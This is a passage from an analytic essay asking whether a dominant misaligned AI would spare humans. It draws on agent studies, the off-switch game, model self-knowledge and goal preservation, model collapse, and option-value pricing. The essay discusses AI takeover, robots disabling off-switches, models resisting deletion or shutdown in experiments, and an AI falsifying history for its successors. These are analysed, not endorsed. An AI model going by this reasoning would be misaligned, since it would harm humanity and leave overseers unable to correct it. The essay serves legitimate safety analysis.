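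*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model should complete one task but refuse or ask a question on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting records. On average, the models got 80.6 per cent of the first kind right and 59.1 per cent of the second. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. A model that always acted, or always refused, would score zero on this measure.

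About half of the pairs asked the agent to change something, for example by sending an email, and the rest asked only for information. A model that guarded against irreversible mistakes should have been more careful before changing something. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this. The models correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8 per cent of those that didn't. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. But some changes are easy to undo, so the comparison is only an indirect test of whether models take irreversibility into account.

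Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on actions they could not undo. In a typical task, the agent was asked to cancel a named person's flight reservation, and either one or two reservations matched the name. The researchers varied what the agent saw in its search results and recorded how often it went ahead without asking. They tested 36 earlier models, running each 80 times in almost every condition, and separately tested three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

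| What the search showed | Earlier models that acted (% of runs) | Newest models that acted (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 96–100 |
| Both of two matching records | 20 | 0 |
| One record and a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| One of two records, with no hint of the other | 79 | 93–100 |

When the search gave a count, most earlier models could report the second record if asked, but more than half of their runs still ended in an irreversible action. The newest models looked up the second record every time and then never acted. The *AgentAbstain* results come from older models, so they probably understate how cautiously the best agents now act.

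Irreversibility does seem to have had some effect. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier models a way to undo the action, the models that had been holding back acted more often. An instruction in the prompt to do only what the user's words authorised cut the earlier models' rate in the count condition from 54 to 9 per cent. It also made them less likely to act when there was just one record, so part of the effect was a general reluctance to act.

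We can learn little from these experiments about a dominant AI, even if the newest models continue to do well. The models were trying to find out what a user wanted, on that user's behalf, and could resolve their doubts in seconds with another search or a question. A dominant AI unsure whether it would ever need humans might have to wait centuries to find out, and it would be waiting for its own benefit. Zhao and colleagues' standard also differs from option value. It requires an agent to look or ask however unlikely a second match is, whereas an agent reasoning about option value would weigh that chance against the time and effort of checking. A model could meet the standard perfectly because it was trained to check with users before deleting things, and it might well stop checking if it later stopped caring what users wanted.

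The newest models went ahead almost every time when there was no hint of a second record, which is perhaps the condition most relevant to a dominant AI. This was understandable, because the description of the search tool implied that it returned every match. But a dominant AI could be in much the same position with humans. If nothing it knows suggests that humans might be useful, it has no particular reason to wait, even if a use exists.

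## Uncertainty about its own goals and its successors

An AI that knows of no use for humans may still be unsure what it is trying to achieve, and this could give it a reason to keep them. Humans built it, so they might be able to tell it something about its goals. It might also discover, after more thought, that it valued them all along. A paperclip maximizer could be uncertain in four ways:

- It may not know what its goal is now. It behaves as if it wanted paperclips, but it may have misread itself.
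- It may not know how its goal applies once its picture of the world changes, for example if new physics makes it unclear what counts as a paperclip.
- It may not know whether its goals will change. After rewriting itself a few times, it might want staples.
- It may not know whether there is a universal morality, meaning things that every rational agent ought to do whatever it happens to want.

In each case, humans could matter as informants or as something the AI might turn out to value. The AI would need to keep informants alive only until it had its answers, and sometimes a stored record would do instead. If it might come to value humans themselves, it would have to keep them alive until it knew whether it did, unless it could re-create them.

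### What its goal is now

Turchin tells the AI that it may be working towards the wrong goal and that its makers know the right one. He warns, "If you kill them, you will never know your actual goal." He concludes that the AI should preserve its makers forever, work on extending their lives, and avoid altering their minds, because that might damage their understanding of the goal. If its goal has no upper limit, the AI should also check whether they intended one, since they may have wanted only a single paperclip.

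Even if the AI cared what its makers meant, it wouldn't need to keep anyone alive forever to find out. The makers could explain it in a few days, and design documents and old emails would contain much of the same information. The makers are also a small group. Turchin tries to widen it by telling the AI that all of humanity owns it, but people who had no part in building the AI can't say what the programmers had in mind.

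The more serious objection is that an AI acts on the goals it has. If it wants as many paperclips as possible and learns that its makers wanted only one, it will still want as many as possible. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. The makers' intention would matter to the AI only if its goal referred to that intention, for example if it wanted to do whatever they had meant. But an AI with that goal would be more or less aligned, so uncertainty about what its makers intended gives an AI that is indifferent to people little reason to keep them alive.

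A better argument, from the 2023 letter by Miller and his co-authors, is that the AI may be wrong about its real goal. They mention mesa-optimization, in which training that rewards one thing produces a system that pursues something else. Such a system might also misdescribe its own goal, as people do their motives. They add that the AI could have deliberately hidden part of its goal from itself. If it hated seeing a certain text, an enemy might blackmail it by threatening to display that text, so it might be safer not knowing about the aversion. They ask the AI to spare humans until it is extremely confident that it understands itself.

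An AI that killed everyone and then found that it had cared about them would have made a mistake by its own standards, so this argument really is about option value. But humans probably wouldn't reveal the hidden goal, because people who train an AI choose the training without knowing in detail what goal it will produce. The best evidence is in the AI's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training records and the AI's past behaviour, all of which could outlast humanity. On this argument, the only reason to keep humans alive is that the AI might turn out to care about them.

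How likely that is depends on where the goal came from. An AI that learned from human writing and approval is more likely to have some hidden concern for people than for most other things, though it could also have a hidden wish to be rid of them. The AI would then have to compare the two possible goals, whereas the two-period model measured everything in one unit, such as paperclips. An AI that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that it really values human lives has no obvious exchange rate between lives and paperclips, and without one it can't tell whether V is thirty times k or a tiny fraction of it.

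### How well current models know themselves

Language models provide some evidence that an AI can be wrong about its own goals, but it is indirect because researchers mostly test whether models can predict their own behaviour rather than whether they know their goals.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models from six laboratories, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, lied under pressure, cheated on a task or behaved in other such ways, and asked it to predict those rates. When a model saw only a description of the situation, its predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with its behavior, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But its behavior correlated more strongly with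 its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) and with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35).

The most advanced models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. When a high rate was harmful, models gave lower figures for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar gave Claude Sonnet 4 a record of how another model had behaved in some conditions. It predicted that model's behavior in the other conditions better than the model itself did from the same record (0.28 against 0.19). If a dominant AI were equally bad at predicting its own behavior, it might benefit from an outside observer. But the observer in this experiment was another AI working from records, so the result gives no reason to keep humans for that role.

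*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) shows that a model can be wrong about what affects even a single answer. In one example, a short misleading claim in the prompt changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both models answered that the edit would make no difference. Training improved such self-reports, but probably by teaching models to predict behaviour better rather than by giving them access to its causes.

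*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), however, reviews experiments in which models accurately described habits they had picked up in training, or reported on some of their internal processes without having learned to do so. These experiments don't establish whether a model knows its terminal goal, and it isn't clear that current models have one. A superintelligence could presumably study its own weights far more thoroughly than these models can, so any doubt about its present goal might not last long after it took power.

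### The off-switch game

Some researchers have tried to make AIs uncertain about their goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this as one of three ways to stop an AI from resisting shutdown. The standard model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and let the human decide, which yields U if she approves and 0 if she switches the robot off.

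*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to Alice, U, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60.

- If Rob books at once, it expects the average of that range, which is 10.
- If Rob asks first, Alice approves only when U is positive. This has a 60 per cent chance of happening, and U then averages 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

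Rob gains 8 by deferring, because Alice vetoes the bookings she would dislike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with Alice's decision as the free information.

The gain shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If U is uniform from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. Neth shows how easily such a small gain disappears. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, because she is lying, deceiving herself or speaking over a bad line. Deferring is then worth

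0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. Russell's original example is much more forgiving. There the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, so Rob should defer unless Alice is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time.

Deference can also fail when the assumptions of Good's theorem don't hold, for example if the AI gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Neth doubts that advanced AIs will be certain of revising their beliefs correctly, partly because exact revision takes an impractical amount of computation. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

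Sometimes the robot's model of the human's interests is wrong. Miller and his co-authors ask any AI that thinks it shares human values but still wants to exterminate everyone to check whether it has made a sign error. Ryan Carey studied nearly the same case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) and found that a robot with a sign error in its model of what the human wants may ignore shutdown commands.

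In all these versions, the robot is trying to serve the human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists Russell's three principles for safe AI, the first of which is that the AI's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. A dominant AI that is indifferent to people has no such objective. Suppose Rob wants paperclips, and the booking will yield between −40 and 60 of them, with an average of 10. Alice still approves 60 per cent of the time, but for reasons unrelated to paperclips. Deferring is now worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, so Rob should book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out more generally that if the human's choice is unrelated to the robot's payoff, deferring can never beat the better of acting and switching off.

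Humans can therefore help an AI learn its goals only to the extent that their answers depend on what those goals are. A dominant AI would also have good reason to distrust them. If it asked people whether its true goal required their survival, most would say yes whether or not it did, so the AI would learn little from asking.

A dominant AI could also listen to humans without obeying them. Neth notes that Rob would do at least as well if it could hear Alice's answer and then still choose for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information about the objective. They say that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its off-switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide. Even in Russell's example, Alice's answer is worth 8 to Rob only until she gives it. After that, she would be worth keeping as an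 informant only if she could answer further questions that Rob couldn't yet ask.

### When its picture of the world changes

New questions of this kind could come up if the AI's concepts stopped fitting the world. An AI that has always known what a paperclip is might learn to make clips too small to hold any paper, or find that simulating a paperclip takes far fewer resources than bending wire. It could not tell from its old goal whether these count as paperclips. Turchin advises the AI not to change its model of the world, in case its goals lose their meaning, but he also expects it to keep learning about the universe, so it could hardly follow this advice.

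An AI that is unsure how its goal applies to a new case could ask humans. People invented paperclips, for example, and a piece of bent wire is a paperclip because of how they use it. Living people can consider cases that nobody foresaw, which an archive of past answers wouldn't cover. This is a better reason to keep people alive than doubt about what the AI's makers intended, because the makers would only need to resolve that doubt once. But running copies of human minds would do just as well, and so might an accurate model of human judgement built from records.

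The AI would also have to care how people would extend the concept of a paperclip. It might, if it had learned its goal from human examples and treated human usage as the authority. Otherwise, if its understanding of physics changed, it could decide for itself what counts as a paperclip, perhaps by choosing whatever its own internal test scored highest.

Some goals refer to people more directly. An AI that learned to seek users' approval might still want approval after it took over, and it would then need people to give it. It might be satisfied with a few thousand people whom it had drugged or deceived into approving of everything. Since it would already know what it wanted humans for, option value would not be its reason for keeping them alive.

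### A universal morality

Miller and his co-authors also ask the AI to consider that science or mathematics might one day reveal a universal morality, and that biological life might have value under it. Many philosophers are moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants, and an AI might reasonably give this view a substantial probability.

But the AI would have a reason to wait only if several other things were true. It would have to be able to discover the morality and be willing to act on it. The morality would also have to forbid killing humans, rather than, say, recommend replacing them with happier beings. Suppose the AI gives even chances that a universal morality exists, that it can be discovered and that it forbids the killing, and a one in 100 chance that the AI would act on it. The overall chance is then one in 800. If the discovery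 could come at any time in the next thousand years, that is roughly one in 800,000 per year, compared with the threshold of one in 1,400 in the example from the two-period model. A much larger V would lower the threshold, but an AI that doesn't yet care about morality has no clear way to say what V is.

The most doubtful step is the claim that discovering the moral truth would motivate the AI. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling any motivation to avoid it. If this is possible, a paperclip maximizer could learn the whole moral truth and keep making paperclips. If it is impossible, fully accepting the moral truth would change what the AI wanted, so an AI that wished to go on making paperclips would have a reason to avoid learning it.

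Humans might have little to contribute to the AI's search for the correct morality. If the AI can find it through mathematics alone, it doesn't need their help. If moral knowledge depends on knowing what pain or affection feels like, and the AI can't feel them, it might need living people or running copies of their minds. Otherwise, the only reason to keep humans alive would be that the correct morality might turn out to protect them.

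### Whether its goals will change

Suppose the AI expects its goals to change, and thinks that a century from now it may well care about people. This doesn't make keeping humans alive for its later self more valuable to it now, because it has to decide by the goals it has today. V in the two-period model is what humans would be worth in paperclips, so the later self's affection for them adds nothing to it. A later self that spent its resources on human welfare would make fewer paperclips, which the present AI would count as a loss.

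An AI in this position would do better to prevent the change. A pacifist would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing, because he doesn't want anyone to be killed. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) recounts that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom both expected capable agents to protect their goals from change for this sort of reason, whatever the goals were.

Current models show at most a weak form of this behaviour. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked whether it depends on what a model takes the word "I" to mean. They trained versions of five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on short dialogues that identified the model with one thing, such as its weights, its goal or its whole family of past and future versions. The dialogues explained what would count as the end of the model but expressed no wish to avoid it. They then described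 to the models a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things in a way that would not affect how well the model did its work.

Every version became more likely to resist losing the thing it identified with. The effect was smallest for models that identified with their goal, which rejected a new goal 8 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models that identified with their weights refused to have them deleted 45 points more often. The goal-identified models also agreed to be shut down and replaced by an identical copy in 95 per cent of responses, compared with 47 per cent for the originals. This fits the theory, since an agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to mind which system pursues it.

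The models that identified with their family resisted an end to the family more often, but they became 17 to 35 points more willing to accept every other change, including a new goal. An AI that thought of itself in this way might save something for descendants with different aims. If it expected them to value humans, it would have a reason to keep some humans alive.

These were answers to hypothetical questions, after training designed to change how the models described themselves, so we can't tell from them whether a model would fight to keep its goal. But Hao and Ho also gave models control over a successor. Models that identified with something that can exist in several copies, such as weights or a goal, tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves.

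### Successors and the example it sets

An AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same problem that humans faced when they built it. Turchin argues that a flawed successor would be worse for the AI than being switched off by humans, because humans would probably correct the AI and restart it, while a hostile successor would not let anyone do so. He therefore advises the AI to improve itself slowly and with human help. This advice makes sense for an AI that humans still control, but a dominant AI has no reason to expect that the humans it has already overpowered could protect it from something stronger than itself.

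Miller and his co-authors suggest that sparing humans could also protect the AI by setting a precedent that helps create an equilibrium in which agents do not eliminate their makers. However powerful the AI is, it will have imperfect control over agents it sends to distant stars, because signals can't travel faster than light, and those agents' goals may drift away from its own.

Turchin offers a similar argument based on Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in decision theory. A driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the man can be relied on to pay once they reach town, when he no longer needs the driver. The AI is like the hitchhiker, because humans have already created it and can't force it to reward them. It will want its own creations to be the sort that reward their creator, and Turchin thinks the best way to achieve this is to reward humans itself.

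It is hard to explain why a successor would follow the AI's example. Once the successor can destroy the AI, its gain from doing so doesn't depend on how the AI treated humans. The example would matter if the successor expected successors of its own and thought they would spare it only if it had spared its maker. This pattern could be stable, because each generation would fear the next. But a pattern in which every generation kills its maker would be just as stable, because a generation that expects to be killed anyway gains nothing by sparing its maker. A generation that had learned to control its successors completely could also kill its maker without fear of them, and earlier generations that foresaw this would have less reason to spare their own makers.

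Even if the chain held, the AI might not gain enough from it. Suppose it sets aside a share f of its resources R for humans. In return, there is a probability q that a successor with resources S overthrows it and then sets aside the same share for it. The AI gives up f·R and expects to get back q·f·S, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if

q·S > R

The share f cancels out, because a small reserve for humans is a precedent only for a small reserve for the AI. Advocates of sparing humans often stress how small a share humans would need, but that doesn't change how much larger the successor's resources must be. If q is one in a hundred, the successor must have more than a hundred times the AI's resources. That isn't absurd for an AI that rules one solar system and expects its successors to fill a galaxy. But filling it might take millions of years, and any discounting of the future would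 count against waiting.

The precedent also differs somewhat from the one Miller et al. describe, because a dominant AI has already taken power from humans by the time it decides whether to spare them. It sets an example of overthrowing its makers and then keeping some of them alive. A successor could follow this example faithfully by leaving the AI running on a few computers with no factories, which would be of little use to an AI that wants paperclips. If the AI had kept humans only for their option value, the successor might likewise keep the AI only until it was sure the AI was of no use.

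The AI has more direct ways to protect itself. It can try to build successors that share its goal, or that have a terminal wish not to harm it. Turchin himself expects a parent AI to test its offspring in simulations, where they can't tell who their creator is. An AI that could do these things reliably would not need to set a precedent by sparing humans.

A misaligned AI's example might influence its successors through their training data. Hao and Ho changed what models chose using only statements about what the models were, so an AI trained on the history of a predecessor that spared its makers might come to think of itself as the kind of AI that does so. But a dominant AI would also control the records, so it could kill everyone and leave its successors a false history in which it had spared them.

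## Humans as a source of data, scientific knowledge and backup

Even if people can tell the AI little about its own goals, it might learn other things from them. Those who argue that an AI would find humans useful mostly cite four uses: humans write the text from which AIs learn, they can serve as subjects in experiments, they are the only known species whose evolution led to advanced technology, and they might be able to restart the AI's machines after a disaster. Turchin adds menial jobs, such as sorting garbage, but admits that nanotechnology could do that more cheaply.

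### Text to learn from

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. If AIs got steadily worse when they learned from one another's output, a dominant AI would have a reason to keep people writing. Researchers call this decline model collapse, and it became widely known after Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature* in July 2024.

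One problem with training models on other models' output is that rare things drop out. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 of the words people write, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't, a second model that learns only from this output will never use the word, and neither will any later model trained in the same way.

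In a 2023 version of the work, Shumailov's group trained a small language model on real text and then trained each new version on the output of the last. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the error on real text rose at first but then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and researchers with different definitions had sometimes drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. The most alarming results came from experiments in which each model learned only from its predecessor's output. If new output is added to the old data instead of replacing it, the average error doesn't grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much.

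Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) say that collapse is inevitable for models that learn only from AI-generated data and that recovery is nearly impossible. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a model that learns only from another model's output and doesn't collapse, because the other model draws on stable sources.

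Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out how much real data is enough in a simple case. Their model is just a bell curve. In each round it receives a batch of real samples mixed with samples from its own latest version, without knowing which are which, and they refit the curve to all the data so far. The curve converges on the truth if, and only if, this sum is infinite:

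sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

With batches of equal size, the new batch's share of the data falls roughly as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and those fractions add up to infinity. Any fixed share of real data in each batch, even 1 per cent, is therefore enough for learning, but learning can be very slow. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the average improves about as fast as with real data alone. If 90 per cent is synthetic, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data, rather than twice as much.

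An AI that had killed everyone would receive no new human text, so the sum would be finite and the curve would not converge. But Turgeman and Tirer also prove that the expected squared error in the average never exceeds twice its value with the original real sample, no matter how much synthetic data is used to fit the curve. The AI could avoid even this added error by labelling its own output and leaving it out of the training data. Language is far more complicated than a bell curve, but an AI worried about model collapse would seem to need the archive of human writing more than living writers.

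AIs can also improve without human examples if they have some other way to check their answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model set itself programming puzzles and tried to solve them, while ordinary software ran the code and checked the results. The model was not rewarded for setting puzzles that it always or never solved, and among the rest it was rewarded more for harder ones. The trained model scored on average 1.8 percentage points higher in mathematics and coding than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Two versions with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had trained only on code.

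Every version started from a model that had already learned from a lot of human text, so the experiment is evidence that an AI can do without more human-written problems, but not that it could have done without human writing from the start. The method also needs a reliable automatic check, which exists for whether a program works but not for whether a joke is funny. An AI that wanted to know what people find funny would learn more from new human text than from puzzles it set itself. But it would mainly want to know this to please, predict or persuade people, which it would not need to do if they were all dead.

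### Experiments on minds and bodies

An archive is less useful for answering questions that nobody asked while people were alive. For example, it might not show how people would respond to a new drug or a new argument. With living humans, the AI could test this. It might learn how brains store memories, or how they do so much on so little energy, and use the answers to build better machines. Turchin adds that each person holds a lot of unique information that would be almost impossible to reconstruct later.

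It would not need many people for most of these questions. The standard error, which measures how far an average from a sample is likely to be from the true average, is

standard error = σ / √n

where σ is the spread of the trait among individuals and n is the number of people in the sample. Suppose the AI measures something with a spread of 15 points. With 10,000 people the standard error is 0.15. A million people, a hundred times as many, would reduce it to 0.015, which is only ten times as precise. All eight billion would bring it down to about 0.00017, and it is hard to think of a purpose for which the AI would need that.

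Extra text has the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text are available for training. They also cite a 2024 figure of 100 billion words a day for OpenAI's output, and put ChatGPT's share at a thousandth of everything humanity produces. On these figures, humanity produces about 100 trillion words a day, so an AI that recorded everyone could double the available text in less than two weeks. If errors fell with the square root of the amount of text, doubling it would cut them by 29 per cent, and cutting them by another 29 per cent would require doubling it again.

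A large population matters more if the AI is interested in rare cases. A group of 8,000 people would have a less than 1 per cent chance of including anyone with a one-in-a-million trait, while about 8,000 people in the present population would have it. But if the trait is genetic and the AI has a record of the gene, it could perhaps produce someone who has it. Running copies of human brains would also let the AI repeat an experiment on the same mind as often as it liked, which it can't do with a living person who remembers the last attempt.

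Being useful as experimental subjects would be bad for people. One commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* feared that arguments of this kind might make extinction less likely but terrible suffering more likely, and doubted that they would encourage an AI to give people lives worth living.

### The one observed case of evolved intelligence

A dominant AI may also want to know about minds it hasn't met. If it expands into space, it could run into aliens, or AIs that aliens built, and a wrong guess about how they behave might cost it a great deal. Turchin suggests that it would need to simulate the human past to estimate how likely a civilisation is to produce an AI like itself. This would help it to resolve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, and to predict what kinds of alien AI exist. He thinks these simulations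 may be harder to run if it has killed the humans. (He also mentions that it might trade information about them to aliens.)

Humans are valuable for this purpose because they are the only example, but for the same reason there is a limit to what the AI can learn from them. Suppose it wants to know the average of some trait, such as willingness to cooperate with strangers, across all technological species. If it has studied k species and n individuals from each, its standard error is

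√(τ²/k + σ²/(k·n))

where τ is the spread between species and σ is again the spread between individuals. With only one species, studying more individuals reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If τ is 10 and σ is 15, a hundred humans give a standard error of 10.11 and eight billion give 10.00. The AI would have eighty million times as many subjects and be about 1 per cent more precise.

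The example is also biased, because any AI that looks into its origins will find a species that built it, however rare such species are. It therefore can't infer from the existence of humans that intelligence evolves often. It could learn more about the steps that led to humans, such as how long each one took and which ones other animals also achieved. Much of that evidence is in fossils, genomes and the behaviour of apes, crows and octopuses, and much of the rest is already recorded in libraries.

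Living humans would let the AI test its simulations. The AI could model how primates came to form states, predict how a real group of people would behave in some new situation, and then watch them. If the prediction failed, it would know that its model of aliens probably had similar faults. It might not discover which tests it needed until it detected something strange in another galaxy. By then it could not test anyone it had killed, unless it could re-create people accurately. Of the four uses, this one gives the AI the strongest reason to wait, although it would probably need only a few hundred people.

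### Restarting the machines

*You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, an essay for a prize on AI forecasts, argues that an AI would keep people alive because computers break down. Its author had worked on hardware in Google's datacentres and thought that most people underestimate how much repair it needs and how long the supply chains are. He suggested testing whether an AI could manage without humans by looking for a datacentre that runs without human help or a working global economy. The essay also proposes that, since nobody can predict the distant future, the AI might want humans as a hedge, because they are another kind of intelligence, vulnerable to different dangers.

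Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that the need for repairs was a good argument against killing everyone suddenly but not against gradually replacing people with automation. Another commenter thought the AI could run for a decade without maintenance if it kept many spare disk drives switched off and stored extra copies of its data. Fans, capacitors and spinning disks tend to fail before the chips, which are the hardest parts to make. A dominant AI that can already run its industry without people doesn't need them for ordinary repairs.

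The argument for keeping humans as a backup is stronger, because spare machines are no help if the same event disables them too. A solar storm might burn out unprotected electronics everywhere but leave people unhurt. A software fault shared by every copy of the AI would not affect human brains. A few people with instructions might be enough to restart dormant machines, but rebuilding a chip industry would take many more, along with schools, farms and mines to support them.

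The AI would also have to consider whether these people would want to help. A disaster that disabled the AI would give humans their first chance since the takeover to be free of it, so they would have good reason not to switch it back on. It could deceive them about what the switch did, or breed and educate them to be loyal, but it couldn't be sure this had worked until it was disabled. Simple robots in a shielded vault could restart it without this risk. It could also put copies of itself on several planets, or build a caretaker AI to a different design so that the two were unlikely to share a fault. Keeping humans as a backup would be insurance, so it would add to their option value only if the AI might later discover a danger that only they could survive.

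### Whether humans are ever the best means

Yudkowsky and Soares think arguments like these overlook the alternatives. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on their book's website, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Someone might hope it would spare us because human bodies are symmetrical and humans make car wheels. But the AI could rearrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical things. Even if it had an odd idea of symmetry that favoured humans, it would get more of what it wanted by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the copies with few resources than by letting the present population live as it pleases.

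They compare this to egg farming. People have no more efficient way of making eggs than keeping hens, so hens survive in huge numbers. But farmers have bred them to lay faster, and many live in dreadful conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. Even this sort of usefulness may not last. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeeded, there would be far fewer cows.

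*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* also disputes the idea that an AI would want human advice. It says that a human and an AI playing chess together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone, and that doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's often do worse than the AI. It adds that an AI that wanted a variety of opinions could design minds that differed from one another far more than humans do and used less energy.

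*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that an AI might investigate the world without feeling anything like curiosity, and that a curious AI could build minds more fascinating than ours. If it cared about its history, it might keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged rather than keep us alive. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss the hope that an AI would protect humans as conservationists protect nature. They point out that people care more about pandas than about giant earwigs, and that many would happily alter the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI with similar instincts might decide to edit loneliness or music out of people.

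These replies name something the AI might want and propose a way to get it that uses fewer resources. They work against the claim that the AI would keep humans as artists, workers or advisers. But the option value argument concerns uses that the AI hasn't thought of yet, and nobody can compare humans with the alternatives for those. Still, if humans are the best means to almost none of the ends we can think of, they are probably the best means to very few of the others. This should lower our estimate of the discovery rate, though it is unclear by how much.

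Suppose humans are the best means to only one purpose in a million, but a fast-learning AI comes across a thousand new purposes a year. The chance that it finds a use for humans in a given year is then about one in 1,000. That is above the threshold of one in 1,400 in the example from the two-period model, so the AI should wait if the use would be worth thirty times what it gains by killing everyone, as the example assumes. But most new purposes would presumably be minor. Without an estimate of how often valuable purposes turn up, we can't tell from "almost never" whether the AI should wait.

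Alternatives to humans limit how much the AI can lose by killing everyone, just as an ability to re-create humans would. Suppose building a substitute would use up three times what the AI would gain by killing everyone. The AI would then have reason to wait only if the discovery were about fourteen times as likely, with a chance of at least one in 100 per year. A superintelligence that can design minds to order might build many substitutes using much less than that. Humans would be hardest to replace when the AI's question was about humans themselves, such as whether its model of their evolution is right.

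### Pricing a use that nobody has found yet

Economists have tried to price undiscovered uses before, for wild species. Many drugs come from plants and other organisms, and in the 1990s some conservationists hoped drug companies would pay to preserve rainforests in case an unknown species held a cure. According to *The Price of Biodiversity* in Issues in Science and Technology, some of the projections ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

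Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated the most that a company should pay to save one more species. The amount was modest even on favourable assumptions, and small changes to those assumptions made it drastically lower. In the habitats richest in species, it came to less than $21 a hectare, far too little to stop anyone from clearing the land.

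Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, set out the reasoning in a simple form. A researcher tests species one at a time, and each has the same independent chance p of providing the drug, which is worth R. If n other species are available, the value of one more is

p · R · δⁿ · (1 − p)ⁿ

The extra species matters only if all the others fail, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and it then succeeds with probability p. The factor δⁿ accounts for the delay of testing the others first. The table below ignores this delay and assumes that the drug is worth $1 billion and a million other species are available.

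| Chance that a given species works | Chance that at least one of the million works | Value of one more species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | $90 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | $368 |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.99% | $0.45 |

The extra species is almost certainly redundant if useful species are common, and almost certainly useless if they are rare. Whatever the value of p, the extra species is worth at most about R divided by 2.7n, and in this example it reaches that maximum when p is one in a million. The million species together are then worth about $632 million, so the collection can be valuable even when one more species adds little. Simpson and Sedjo compare this to the old paradox that water, which we can't live without, costs less than diamonds.

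They also concluded that investing in faster tests probably wouldn't make conservation more attractive. Faster testing raises δ towards 1, but the table already assumes that testing is instantaneous. A superintelligence that could examine a species in a microsecond would therefore have no reason to value the species above the table's figures.

Critics objected that real researchers use what they know about chemistry and ecology to start with the most promising species rather than choosing at random, and that a promising species can be worth much more than an average one. In some simulations, this made certain genetic resources valuable enough to pay for their conservation. Simpson and Sedjo agreed that real searches are more selective than their model but doubted that this would change the outcome much. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical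 Product Research*, argued that most estimates left out part of the benefit to society, because a drug company can't charge patients everything a cure is worth to them. This gap wouldn't exist for a dominant AI, since it would be looking for things to use itself and would receive their full value.

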